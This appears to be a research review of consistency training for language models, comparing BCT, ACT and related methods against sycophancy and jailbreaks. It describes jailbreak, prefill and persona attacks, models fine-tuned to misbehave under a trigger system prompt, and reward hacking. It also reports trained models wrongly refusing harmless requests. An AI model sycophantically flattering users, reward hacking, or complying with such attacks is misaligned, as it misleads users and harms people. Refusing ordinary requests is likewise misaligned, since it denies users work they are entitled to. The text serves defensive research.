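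Llama's gains in consistency are probably overstated. Choi built the test from questions that Llama answered reliably under some wordings but not others, so almost any further training would have made it more consistent on them, through regression to the mean. Choi didn't use Mistral or Qwen to select the questions, and their spreads changed by only 0.7 to 2 points. Choi also compared the trained models only with the untrained ones, so we can't tell whether the paraphrase check achieved more than ordinary training on the same questions would have.

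In *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025), Raj and colleagues use a series of prompts to steer a model towards the same answer for every paraphrase of a question, then fine-tune models on the resulting question-answer pairs. They report that the fine-tuned models were more than twice as consistent as the originals, including on datasets not used in the fine-tuning. The agreement comes from the training data, so if the prompts steer the model to a wrong answer, that answer would become the target for every wording.

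*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment* (Zhao et al., 2024) follows training on extra wordings with a second training stage. The first stage fine-tunes a model on paraphrased instructions, with no change to the loss. The model then rates its own responses to similar instructions, and the second stage trains it to prefer the ones it rated higher. This needs no human ratings, but it can reinforce mistakes that the model rated highly.

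## Experiments on flattery and jailbreaks

The related prompts so far have mostly been paraphrases or templates. Safety researchers apply the same idea to a clean prompt and a wrapped one, which is the same prompt with added text that should not change the model's response. When a user mentions which answer they favour, models tend to endorse it even when it is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. When a user puts a harmful request inside a jailbreak, such as a fictional setting or a role for the model to play, the model may help with something it would refuse if asked plainly.

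The methods below all keep the clean output fixed and change only the wrapped one. But a user's opinion is sometimes good evidence, and a model that learns to ignore opinions would miss correct hints. In the multiple-choice tests, the user always suggests a wrong answer, so they can't detect this problem.

### The clean answer as the target

Chua, Rees and colleagues proposed the simplest method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), in 2024. It uses supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to give the wrapped prompt the same answer it gave to the clean prompt.

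BCT looks like fine-tuning without a penalty, but its loss is a consistency penalty. Let q be the model's distribution over answers to the clean prompt, frozen before training, and let p_θ be its distribution over answers to the wrapped prompt. For any answer y, −log p_θ(y) equals −log q(y) plus log(q(y)/p_θ(y)). Averaging over answers sampled from q gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[-\log p_\theta(y)\big] \;=\; H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

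H(q), the entropy of the frozen distribution, doesn't depend on θ, so minimising the cross-entropy is the same as minimising the KL divergence between the clean and wrapped outputs. Suppose the model gives answer A probability 0.9 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the wrapped one, with the rest on answer B. The expected cross-entropy is 0.693 nats. Training can remove only the 0.368 nats that come from divergence, because the other 0.325 are entropy.

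The identity holds only if the program samples answers from q. If it always takes the most likely answer instead, training pushes the probability of A on the wrapped prompt towards 1 rather than 0.9, and the model becomes more confident with the wrapper than without it.

The penalty is the whole loss here, so there is no task loss on true answers and no weight λ. The learning rate and the number of updates determine how far the model moves. The frozen target gives some protection against collapse. On a varied set of questions, a model that always answered "A" would have a high loss because the frozen answers differ from question to question.

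Jailbreak training does not penalize a model for refusing too much. The clean prompts are all harmful requests that the model refuses, so every target is a refusal, and a model that refused everything would have a low loss. Developers therefore need to check how often the trained model refuses harmless requests.

### Matching activations instead of answers

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a method of their own, activation consistency training (ACT). ACT works on the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. It trains the wrapped prompt's activations to match those that the original model produced on the clean prompt:

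$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\| h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\text{clean}}) \big\|^2$$

Here h is the activation at token t and layer l, and θ₀ are the original parameters. The average covers all layers, but only the tokens at the end that both prompts share. Training on every position made the model behave erratically. ACT uses no answers, so it can't teach the model to copy the wording of a particular reply.

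Before training anything, the team copied clean activations directly into Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, as it read the wrapped prompt. Copying at all layers raised the rate at which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%, while copying at a single layer gave only 65%. Gemma 2 2B gets 39% of these questions wrong on its own, so if its errors are spread evenly over three wrong options, it would pick the suggested answer about 13% of the time even if the suggestion had no influence. Copying at all layers therefore removed nearly all of the wrapper's effect. ACT reached 64%, about two-fifths of the improvement from copying at all layers.

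Irpan and colleagues tested four open Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. They trained only the attention parameters and chose the learning rate separately for each method. They used each loss alone, with a weight of 1 for BCT and 0.0001 for ACT, so the weights don't set a balance between two goals. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant also changes the updates very little with AdamW, the optimiser they used.

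### Results on sycophancy

The training questions came from three multiple-choice and reasoning benchmarks. The test used MMLU questions, both clean and wrapped in a prompt where the user suggests a wrong answer. Each table cell gives the share of wrapped questions on which the model avoided the user's suggestion, followed by its accuracy on the clean questions.

| Model | Untrained | BCT | ACT |
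|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9%, 61.0% | 61.7%, 61.6% | 64.0%, 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4%, 76.9% | 80.0%, 78.7% | 82.4%, 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1%, 65.9% | 74.0%, 66.0% | 73.3%, 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8%, 81.4% | 79.5%, 82.3% | 80.1%, 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0%, 90.3% | 89.2%, 89.1% | 86.7%, 87.8% |

Resistance to the user's suggestion rose by an average of 9.8 points with BCT and 10.3 with ACT. Accuracy on clean questions rose by 0.4 points with BCT and fell by 0.3 with ACT. Irpan and colleagues conclude that the two methods work equally well on sycophancy, which is a fair description of the average results.

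It is less fair for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where BCT did better on both measures. ACT raised that model's resistance by only 0.7 points and lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points, so a developer would have done better to leave the model unchanged. BCT also lowered Flash's accuracy, by 1.2 points. The published margins imply about 7,500 test questions. Treating the two runs as independent samples gives an interval of roughly −2.2 to −0.2 points for that change, so the loss is probably real, though small.

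Flash picked the suggested answer 14% of the time before BCT and 11% after. Without any hint, it would pick that answer about 3% of the time if its errors were spread evenly, so BCT removed less than a third of the wrapper's effect.

The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer its reply to the clean prompt over its reply to the wrapped prompt. DPO gave the best result on Gemma 2 2B, with 72.0% resistance, but lowered resistance on Flash from 86.0% to 73.0%, so the best method evidently depends on the model.

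No baseline was trained on the clean prompts with the same self-generated answers. Such a baseline would have been the closest equivalent to a zero-weight control, and would have shown how much of BCT's gain came from practice at answering multiple-choice questions.

### Results on jailbreaks

For the jailbreak experiments, the team wrapped requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful instructions, in several kinds of misleading text. They kept only the examples where the model refused the clean request and complied with the wrapped one. This left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model.

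The first number in each cell of the table is the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over two test sets of wrapped harmful requests with about 3,100 prompts in all. The second is the share of harmless requests that the model answered, averaged over two sets of harmless requests that look harmful, with only 191 prompts in all.

| Model | Untrained | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8%, 82.5% | 9.5%, 79.8% | 19.4%, 81.6% |
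| Gemma 2 27B | 57.9%, 83.9% | 10.5%, 81.3% | 19.1%, 85.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1%, 93.8% | 27.0%, 89.2% | 57.8%, 94.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0%, 95.1% | 14.7%, 91.2% | 47.5%, 97.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5%, 93.8% | 5.7%, 75.5% | 38.1%, 88.3% |

BCT blocked far more attacks than ACT on every model. On ClearHarm, one of the two attack sets, BCT cut the attack success rate against Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. ACT's shared-token rule probably hurts it here, because a jailbreak that adds text at the end of the request leaves few matching tokens to train on.

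BCT also made Flash wrongly refuse more harmless requests. On one set of 105, the share refused rose from 2% to 27%, as we would expect when every training target is a refusal. For the four Gemma models, the increase averaged only 3 or 4 points. The test had too few harmless prompts to reliably detect a change that small on any one model, but all four got worse, which suggests that the effect is real. The judge was itself a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a deliberately difficult sample, the researchers agreed with 91% of its verdicts on harmful replies but only 79% of its verdicts on refusals.

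Part of Flash's drop in helpfulness comes from how the researchers picked the final run. They ranked runs by the harmonic mean of safety and helpfulness on validation data, and the winning run was very safe but much less helpful. Other learning rates gave smaller safety gains with fewer wrongful refusals, so the learning rate controls the trade-off here, as λ does in a combined loss. A developer who can't accept a 25-point drop on harmless requests would pick a different run. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless prompts with helpful answers to the training data would also fix the problem. This is plausible because refusing everything would then raise the training loss, but they didn't test it.

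Using both losses together on Flash gave almost the same result as BCT alone, with 6.6% of attacks succeeding and 75.7% of harmless requests answered. This was the only run in which the weight of 0.0001 set the balance between the two losses, and that weight may have been too small for ACT to have any influence. The team didn't try other weights.

The two methods also change the network differently. In the sycophancy training of Gemma 3 4B, BCT made the model's answers to clean and wrapped prompts more similar but its activations less similar. ACT made the activations more similar but hardly lowered BCT's loss.

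### Fresh and stale targets

BCT takes its targets from the model it is about to train. Developers often reuse replies that an older model wrote, which saves work but may teach the new model outdated rules or worse answers. Irpan and colleagues measured this by running the same fine-tuning with replies from an older model.

In the sycophancy experiments, training Flash on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo lowered its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4% and made it slightly more sycophantic. This is strong evidence against training on answers from a much weaker model, which are an extreme case of stale data.

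In the jailbreak experiments, the older replies came from the previous model generation. Flash trained on replies from Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 85% of the harmless requests on average, compared with 75.5% when trained on fresh targets, but more attacks succeeded (12.6% compared with 5.7%). Stale data had the opposite effect on Gemma 3 27B, which blocked slightly more attacks but answered only 77% of harmless requests, compared with 91% for BCT. The resulting models differ in how cautious they are, which hides any effect of freshness itself.

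### Attention weights and MLP states

In each transformer layer, attention sets how much each token draws on earlier tokens, and the MLP then processes each token separately. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces a penalty for each part. Attention consistency training penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the attention weights on the clean and wrapped prompts. MLP consistency training penalises one minus the cosine similarity between the MLP's internal states on the same two prompts. Both methods average the penalty over all layers and the tokens the two prompts share, and train a small LoRA adapter. The frozen target comes from running the clean prompt with the adapter switched off.

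They tested both methods, BCT and ACT, on five open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Their main measure of sycophancy is how much more often the model picks a wrong answer when a user suggests it than when nobody does. This is better than the raw rate because it subtracts the model's own errors, and it would turn negative if the model learned to avoid whatever the user suggests. The table averages their results over the five models.

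| Training | Extra choices of the suggested answer | Agreement with the user's opinions | MMLU accuracy | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 points | 90.3% | 68.2% | 27.2% |
| BCT | 32.3 points | 79.3% | 68.0% | 27.9% |
| ACT | 0.4 points | 79.7% | 68.1% | unclear |
| MLP states | 3.5 points | 83.8% | 67.9% | 28.5% |
| Attention weights | 2.7 points | 83.9% | 68.8% | 22.8% |

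The three internal methods almost eliminated the effect of a suggested answer, with no visible loss of accuracy. ACT's average effect is close to zero because the effect was close to zero on each model. This shows that the suggestion largely stopped affecting the models' answers, rather than that the models learned to reject it.

The second column shows less encouraging results from a benchmark where users describe themselves and ask for the model's opinion. A model without sycophancy would score 50%, but every method left the average near 80% or above. BCT's drop came mostly from Gemma 3 27B, which went from 91.7% to 46.2%, while the other four models hardly changed. So a model can learn to ignore a suggested answer in a multiple-choice question and still flatter users who ask for its opinion.

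Irpan and colleagues found that BCT cut successful attacks on Gemma 3 4B by more than half, but Gautam and colleagues found that attack success on ClearHarm rose from 51% to 61% after BCT. The most likely reason for the difference is weaker training in the newer experiments, where only 65 to 175 harmful requests per model passed the filter and the adapters were small. No run tests this explanation, so the table is poor evidence that BCT doesn't work or that the internal methods are better than a well-tuned BCT.

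Attention training looks best on jailbreaks on average, but it made Qwen3-4B more vulnerable. Before training, that model refused nearly everything, and attacks on it succeeded only 4% of the time. After attention training, they succeeded 25% of the time. For ACT, one of the paper's tables lists jailbreak figures, but according to another, the team didn't run the test.

The experiment closest to a sweep of the penalty weight mixes attention training on Gemma 3 4B with an anchor, a KL term that keeps the model's outputs on general text close to those of the original model. Before training, a user's suggestion of an answer raised the rate at which the model chose it by 51.7 points. After training, the increase was 0.5 points with no anchor, 1.7 at an anchor ratio of 0.1, and 22.9 at a ratio of 10, so a strong anchor undoes much of the benefit. The results don't include accuracy, so they don't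 show whether the anchor helped preserve it.

The choice of distance measure mattered more than many other settings. When the team trained MLP states with cosine distance, the effect of the suggestion fell from 53.2 to 7.0 points. Squared error reduced it only to 16.4 points, and squared error on normalised states only to 35.8.

### Other kinds of wrapper

Gautam and colleagues also applied consistency training to four other problems, where BCT did far better than it had on their sycophancy and jailbreak tests.

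In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, so that the model seems to have already agreed. These attacks raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests by 52 points on Llama 3.1 8B and by 36 on Gemma 3 27B. After BCT, they did not raise it on either model. This version of BCT also included a loss on examples of refusals, with a weight of 0.1.

Internal matching can't work against prefills because a token in these models draws only on earlier tokens, and the prefill comes after the whole prompt. The activations on the shared prompt are therefore identical with and without the prefill, so the penalty starts at zero. In practice, attention training changed little, and ACT made Gemma much worse, increasing compliance by 80 points.

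Another attack lists harmless biographical facts about a notorious person until the model starts answering as that person. With 32 facts, the untrained model adopted a harmful identity 93% of the time. After BCT on facts about Hitler alone, the model adopted none of the 44 identities tested. Training on Gandhi worked equally well, so the model had learned something more general than avoiding one person. However, the four test questions were also among the 19 training questions, so the perfect scores show that the training carries over to new people but don't show whether it carries over to new questions.

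Some Gemma models produce replies that read like distress when a user keeps rejecting their answers. After twenty rejections in conversations on everyday topics, 62% of Gemma 3 27B's replies scored as highly distressed. BCT reduced this to zero, while ACT, MLP training and attention training raised it to between 85% and 90%. Ordinary instruction training on the same number of examples raised it to 78%, so further fine-tuning alone doesn't explain BCT's improvement. The researchers argue that the three internal methods fail because most of a long conversation has no counterpart in the clean prompt, so the target provides little information about how the model should respond.

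The last problem concerns models that developers fine-tuned on harmful data under a special system prompt, so that the bad behaviour appears only with that prompt. On one dataset, 29 to 40% of replies were misaligned when the prompt was restored. One pass of BCT on fewer than 200 self-generated examples reduced that share to nearly zero, while extra instruction training reduced it only partly.

Training against one problem sometimes helped with another. On Gemma 3 27B, BCT on jailbreak data cut the effect of a suggested answer by 58%. Oddly, it didn't reduce the jailbreak success rate on ClearHarm, which went from 49% to 51%. The model therefore can't have become less sycophantic by learning to resist jailbreaks in general.

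The paper also warns of harmful transfer, but its main example is unreliable. The main text gives 0.87 as the rate of successful attacks on ClearHarm after BCT against distress, while the appendix gives the same figure as the rate of refusals, so it is unclear whether the training made the model far more dangerous or far safer.

### Training on the model's own replies to the wrapped prompt

BCT prepares its targets once, before training starts. The model learns to continue good replies that it is given, but gets no practice at recovering from a bad start of its own. On-policy consistency training, which another group introduced in 2026, has the model write its own reply to the wrapped prompt. A frozen copy of the model that sees only the clean prompt then scores each token. The loss is the KL divergence in the other direction:

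$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,q)$$

In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, this is 0.511 nats instead of 0.368. BCT trains the model on replies it would give to the clean prompt, while on-policy training uses the replies it gives to the wrapped prompt.

The method's developers compared it with BCT on open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. On wrapped MMLU questions, three models gave sycophantic answers an average of 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after on-policy training.

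Both methods blocked nearly all of a fixed set of jailbreaks. To make the test harder, the team trained a second model to attack each defended model, with up to 40 attempts per request. These attacks succeeded on 94 to 100% of 83 requests before any defence. They succeeded on 17%, 12% and 0% for the three models after BCT, and on 0%, 1% and 0% after on-policy training. An adaptive attacker is a much better test than a fixed list, because the training data may resemble the list.

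The claim that on-policy training largely preserves capability is harder to accept. After jailbreak training, gpt-oss-20b kept most of its ability, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell only from 90.6% to 88.4%. But Qwen3-8B fell from 80.8% to 59.2% on the same test, and from 57.1% to 37.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Qwen3-4B kept its scores on both, but the share of prompts on which it followed every formatting instruction fell from 84.3% to 68.4%.

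BCT usually did worse. After BCT, gpt-oss-20b scored only 6.8% on MATH-500 and 3.5% on GPQA Diamond. Random guessing would score about 25% on GPQA's four-option questions, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Training only on refusals could cause this.

The comparison isn't quite even. BCT ran for five to nine passes over the data at a learning rate ten times that of on-policy training, whereas Irpan and colleagues used a single pass. With fewer passes or a lower learning rate, BCT might have lost much less accuracy. The on-policy runs used a KL weight of 1 or 2, with no published sweep. On-policy training also takes more compute than fine-tuning on stored replies because it needs new ones at every step.

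### Whether the tests could detect a cost

The MMLU test of Irpan and colleagues is large enough to detect a loss of between one and two points on a single model. But it uses multiple-choice questions, as does much of the sycophancy training, and the researchers also used MMLU accuracy to choose the learning rate. The test wouldn't show a loss in other skills. After BCT against jailbreaks, Qwen3-4B lost only about 1.5 points on each of GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, but its instruction-following score fell from 84.3% to 45.3%, a drop that tests of knowledge and mathematics alone would have missed.

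Jailbreak training may have lowered MMLU accuracy more than Irpan and colleagues discuss. An appendix table gives the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash after jailbreak training with BCT as 85.4%. The table has no figure for the untrained model, but untrained Flash scored 90.3% in the sycophancy experiments. If the two tests are the same, jailbreak training lowered accuracy by about 5 points. The two Gemma 3 models in the table scored as well as or better than their untrained versions.

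Gautam and colleagues' own figures contradict their statement that every model stayed within 0.02% of its original performance. ACT training against prefill attacks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU accuracy from 59.4% to 50.6%. After training against distress, Gemma 3 27B scored 77.5% with BCT and about 74 to 75% with the internal methods, compared with 78.6% for the original model. But the 78.6% comes from the model's published description, and the original model scored 73.8% in the sycophancy experiments. Because these baselines are so far apart, the figures don't show whether the training lowered accuracy by 4 points or not at all.

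Irpan and colleagues suggest that BCT could simplify the training of commercial models, but they don't say that Google has used it in a released one. They tested a May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other models in these experiments are open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The leading models of late 2026 are much more capable. Flash was the least sycophantic model in their tests and gained the least from training, so the gains on newer models could be even smaller.

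Newer models usually reason at length before they answer, which creates a further risk for BCT. In the on-policy experiments, some of the stored targets for gpt-oss-20b were missing their reasoning because the reply ran past the length limit. Training on these targets taught the model to skip its reasoning, and its performance collapsed until the researchers removed them.

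## What happens when the model being made consistent is already faulty

Incomplete targets taught gpt-oss-20b to skip its reasoning, and other faults can spread in the same way. A consistency penalty decreases whenever outputs agree, even if they are wrong, so training with it can spread a fault to prompts the model used to handle well.

### Ten wordings, six wrong answers

Suppose a model is asked the same question in ten wordings, and gives the same wrong answer to six and the right answer to four. Training it towards the majority answer turns the four right answers into wrong ones. On a second question, where the model is right on six wordings, the same training corrects the other four. Both results assume that training fully succeeds.

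| | Right answers before | Right answers after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Second question | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 0.47 | 1 |

Average accuracy doesn't change, so a developer who looks only at the average would miss the damage to the first question. A task loss on the true answer would push the model towards that answer for all ten wordings, so the danger is greatest when there are no labels.

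Collecting more votes makes a wrong majority more certain. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyse questions with two possible answers. Let ρ be the probability that the model gives the right one, and let m be the number of independent votes. If ρ is above ½, the probability that the majority is wrong is at most

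$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

If ρ is below ½, the same expression is an upper limit on the probability that the majority is right. At ρ = 0.4, the majority is right 32% of the time with five votes, but only about 2% with 101. Wang and colleagues take votes from repeated samples on one prompt, but the formula also holds for different wordings of the prompt if the answers are independent. They point out that the votes generally don't show which case a question falls into, because a nearly unanimous wrong answer looks as reliable as a right one.

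Repeated rounds of training can make this worse. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which rewarding a wrong majority answer makes that answer more common in the next round of samples, which increases its majority. Wrong majorities are also much more common on harder questions.

### How Africa and Mani built faulty models

Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested this worry by using LoRA to give open models one of four known faults, applying a consistency method, and measuring the fault again.

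- **Reward hacking** means getting a high score without doing the task. The researchers trained models on examples of this and then set them 24 tasks, checking, for instance, whether a model hard-coded the answers to a program's tests.
- **Emergent misalignment** is broad bad behaviour that follows narrow training. Here the training data was 3,000 examples of risky financial advice, and the test was 56 open questions, many on other subjects. GPT-4o rated the replies from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and a coherent reply below 30 counted as misaligned.
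- **Spurious correlation** means relying on a misleading cue. In the training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance were always positive. The test used 4,279 reviews that broke this pattern.
- **Sycophancy** came from about 20 problems on greatest common divisors, in which the user proposed the correct answer and the model confirmed it. The test measured how often the model also confirmed wrong answers.

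There are 108 faulty models. Five models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, each given four faults with five random seeds per fault, account for 100. Two 70-billion-parameter models, given the same four faults with one seed per fault, account for the other eight.

Five of the seven consistency methods create new training labels from the faulty model's own replies:

- Self-confidence samples three replies and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
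- Diverse decoding produces three replies with different sampling procedures, and a separate ranking model picks one.
- Multi-view consistency asks for a plain answer, a step-by-step answer and an answer in JSON. It keeps the plain answer only if it matches at least one of the others.
- Self-refinement has the model write a draft and then improve it.
- Self-rewarding has the model score its single reply from 0 to 5, and puts the score in front of the reply.

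The researchers then fine-tuned the faulty model on these labels with ordinary cross-entropy. The other two methods were BCT and ACT. None of the seven methods trains on true answers, so the study is better evidence about label-free training than about a penalty added to a task loss.

### Which faults grew and which shrank

The table gives the average change in each fault rate, in percentage points, for the models of up to 20 billion parameters. The last column covers all runs, including those with 70 billion parameters.

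| Fault | Rate before | Five labelling methods | ACT | BCT | Runs in which the fault shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 | 63% of 175 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 | 72% of 160 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 | 50% of 173 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 | 25% of 174 |

Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but on average it increased sycophancy. The size of these effects is much less certain than their direction.

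The largest changes, from ACT and BCT, probably come from damaged models. After training, these models averaged 28% and 26% on MMLU, where random guessing scores about 25%. On GPQA they scored 5% and 1.5%, far below guessing, so many of their replies must have been unusable. Models this damaged also can't write a clever hack. A developer would have no use for them, though Africa and Mani describe the result as trading capability for safety.

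The damage may come from how they matched the prompts. Both methods compare the clean and wrapped prompts over the text the two share at the end, but the published example pairs have almost no text in common there. If the program matched unrelated tokens, damage would be unsurprising. Irpan and colleagues also saw damage when they trained ACT on every position.

The effect of the five labelling methods on accuracy is also unclear. In one table, MMLU is 52 or 53% for every method, while in another no model has an average above 42%, although both tables cover the same 482 runs. Neither table includes a score from before the consistency training.

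Most of the average increase in sycophancy under the labelling methods came from one model, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where sycophancy rose by 19.8 points. It fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. The average increase over five models was 4.2 points, so the other three must have changed by less than a point on average. Africa and Mani conclude that instruction tuning protects a model against this effect. That fits the two Llama models, but two of the other three also appear to be base models, so the protection may not be general.

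The last column shows that sycophancy shrank in 25% of runs. The other 75% includes any runs with no change, as well as those in which sycophancy grew. The published significance test (p < 10⁻¹⁰) treats all 174 runs as independent, though they start from at most 27 sycophantic models.

At 70 billion parameters, the effect on reward hacking reversed. Reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23.0 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by 22.2 points. These runs cover only two models, so they are not much evidence about large models in general, but they are a reason to repeat the safety tests at the size a developer plans to release.

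### Selection, or a shift in the training data?

A labelling method can change the fault rate in two ways. It can pick faulty replies more or less often from the candidates for a prompt, or its labels as a whole can differ from the model's usual output, whichever candidate it picks.

Africa and Mani prove that if higher-scoring replies are more often faulty, choosing the highest-scoring of k replies raises the fault rate, and a larger k never lowers it. For example, if 60% of the replies in the top half by score are faulty and 40% of those in the bottom half are, a reply chosen at random is faulty 50% of the time. The highest-scoring of three random replies comes from the top half with probability ⅞, so it is faulty 57.5% of the time. If the score is unrelated to the fault, selection does not change the fault rate.

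In most of their tests, the fault rates of low-scoring and high-scoring replies differed by less than 10 points, so selection couldn't have changed the labels much. The researchers suggest that the main cause is the shift in the data, which they define as the KL divergence of the label distribution from the model's own output distribution. If the labels were plain samples from the model, the divergence would be zero. The expected gradient of their log-probability would also be zero, so the first training step would change nothing on average. But labels sampled at a lower temperature, or revised after a first draft, differ from the model's usual output.

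A control called greedy self-training is meant to separate the effect of selecting replies from the effect of the training data. The model writes one reply to each prompt, always taking the most likely next token, and is then trained on those replies. There is nothing to select, so any effect must come from the data. The control covers four of the five smaller models.

| Labels from | Chooses among several replies? | Change in reward hacking | Change in sycophancy |
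|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy self-training (control) | No | −7.1 | −0.7 |
| Self-confidence | Yes | −2.8 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | Yes | −27.7 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | Keeps or discards one | −2.0 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | No | −11.6 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | No | −1.5 | +6.0 |

For reward hacking, the control supports their explanation because it achieved most of the average reduction without selecting anything. However, diverse decoding did far better than the control.

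Africa and Mani reach a different conclusion about sycophancy. They argue that scoring and selection cause the increase, because sycophancy didn't rise in the control. The table doesn't support this well. The two largest increases came from self-refinement and self-rewarding, which never choose between replies, while diverse decoding, which does, slightly reduced sycophancy. Revising or scoring a reply changes the training data, so a shift in the data could also explain these increases. Only multi-view consistency differed significantly from the control (p = 0.042, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). The control also used greedy decoding, while most of the other methods sampled at random, a difference Africa and Mani acknowledge.

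A run in which a separate reward model chose the labels provides better evidence for selection. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, though the average increase was just 1.5 points.

In the reward-hacking test on Llama-3.1-8B, they also varied the number of candidates from 1 to 16 and found that one worked about as well as any larger number. This test is too small to be conclusive. Its baseline hacking rate is 22.78%, although the same model hacked about 76% of the time elsewhere in the paper. The published changes seem to be relative, because a related table lists a fall of 39% from the same baseline, which can't be in percentage points. The baseline equals 41 out of 180, and nearly every change is a multiple of 1/41. If so, self-confidence removed 7 of 41 hacks with one candidate and 8 with four.

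The related table gives results with some of the labels replaced by another model's. When half came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the reduction in hacking grew from 19.5% to 39.0%. When half came from the 70-billion-parameter Instruct model, it shrank from 24.9% to 2.4%. The source of the labels clearly matters, but about 5 points of any difference could be noise, because the two starting figures should have been equal.

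The most useful experiment still to be done would repeat the candidate test on sycophancy, comparing one reply with three at the same temperature. The researchers also don't report the size of the data shift for each method, so readers can't check whether larger shifts come with larger effects. They say that a complete causal explanation is still an open question.

The paper suggests that sycophancy and reward hacking respond differently because sycophancy is a stable habit and reward hacking is a fragile one. Labels from an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times as much on reward hacking as on sycophancy, but this compares two models rather than one model under different wordings. The explanation fits the reversal at 70 billion parameters only if larger models also hack more coherently, which the paper didn't test.

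### Taking the target from a trusted prompt

The target for consistency training needn't come from a vote. In the example with ten wordings, training towards one of the four right answers would correct the other six. But the developer must already know which wording to trust, because one picked at random has only a 40% chance of producing a right answer.

This assumes the fault is absent on the clean prompt. It was mostly absent in the experiments of Irpan and colleagues, where BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani say that their models were already sycophantic on clean prompts, so the targets contained the fault. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their example of a clean prompt, a plain request for a greatest common divisor, which gives the model no opinion to agree with. The damage to the models may explain the increase just as well.

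The reply also holds only if the wrapper contains nothing relevant. One clean prompt asks what to do with a small emergency fund, and the wrapped version adds that the user will take significant risks for higher returns. A good adviser might well answer the two differently, and training the model to ignore the addition removes a legitimate difference in its answers along with the fault.

Both assumptions are easier to defend for the models that misbehaved only under a special system prompt, because these models were designed to behave well under the clean prompt. Gautam and Shah found in *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training* that BCT's repair of these models also worked for other wordings of the system prompt.

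On the dataset about extreme sports, paraphrased and indirect versions produced at most 3% misaligned replies. A prompt telling the model to be a malicious, evil assistant still produced 11 to 17%, compared with an average of 60% for the original models. When a reader asked whether such training teaches a model to ignore its instructions, the researchers accepted that it might ignore instructions to give harmful advice, but they haven't measured what else it might ignore.

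### The case for consistency as a training goal

Pres and colleagues argue that developers should optimise for consistency despite these risks. Some faults cannot be seen in any single answer. A reply that flatters the user can look reasonable until someone compares it with the reply to a user with the opposite opinion. They note that sycophancy and factual contradictions persist even though developers have already used much of the available internet text, so more data may not remove such faults.

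They also argue that language models can do the checking at scale, because checking whether two answers agree is much easier than writing a correct one. Consistency training might also teach models to be coherent in general, just as instruction tuning teaches them to follow kinds of instruction they never saw in training. The experimental evidence for this is mixed so far. BCT's effects carried over to new system prompts, but PPCL's lower divergence on trained tasks didn't carry over to new ones.

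One ambitious proposal is to train models to describe their own behaviour accurately. Such models would be easier to audit, and supporters of the proposal think this could justify some loss of accuracy in high-stakes uses. One version rewards a model when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. This requires questions with known answers, which most consistency training is meant to avoid needing.

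The position paper by Pres and colleagues has no experiments of its own. They cite the finding that consistency training can amplify sycophancy, but don't work out what it means for their proposal. They argue that consistency training is practical because it only constrains behaviour a model can already produce, but if a model's most stable behaviour is a fault, the constraint may favour that fault. They partly allow for this by recommending a second objective that rewards helpful answers and calling for continued tests for deception. They also acknowledge that strong pressure to be consistent could encourage a model to form a stable picture of itself, which would help a model with bad aims recognise when it is being tested.
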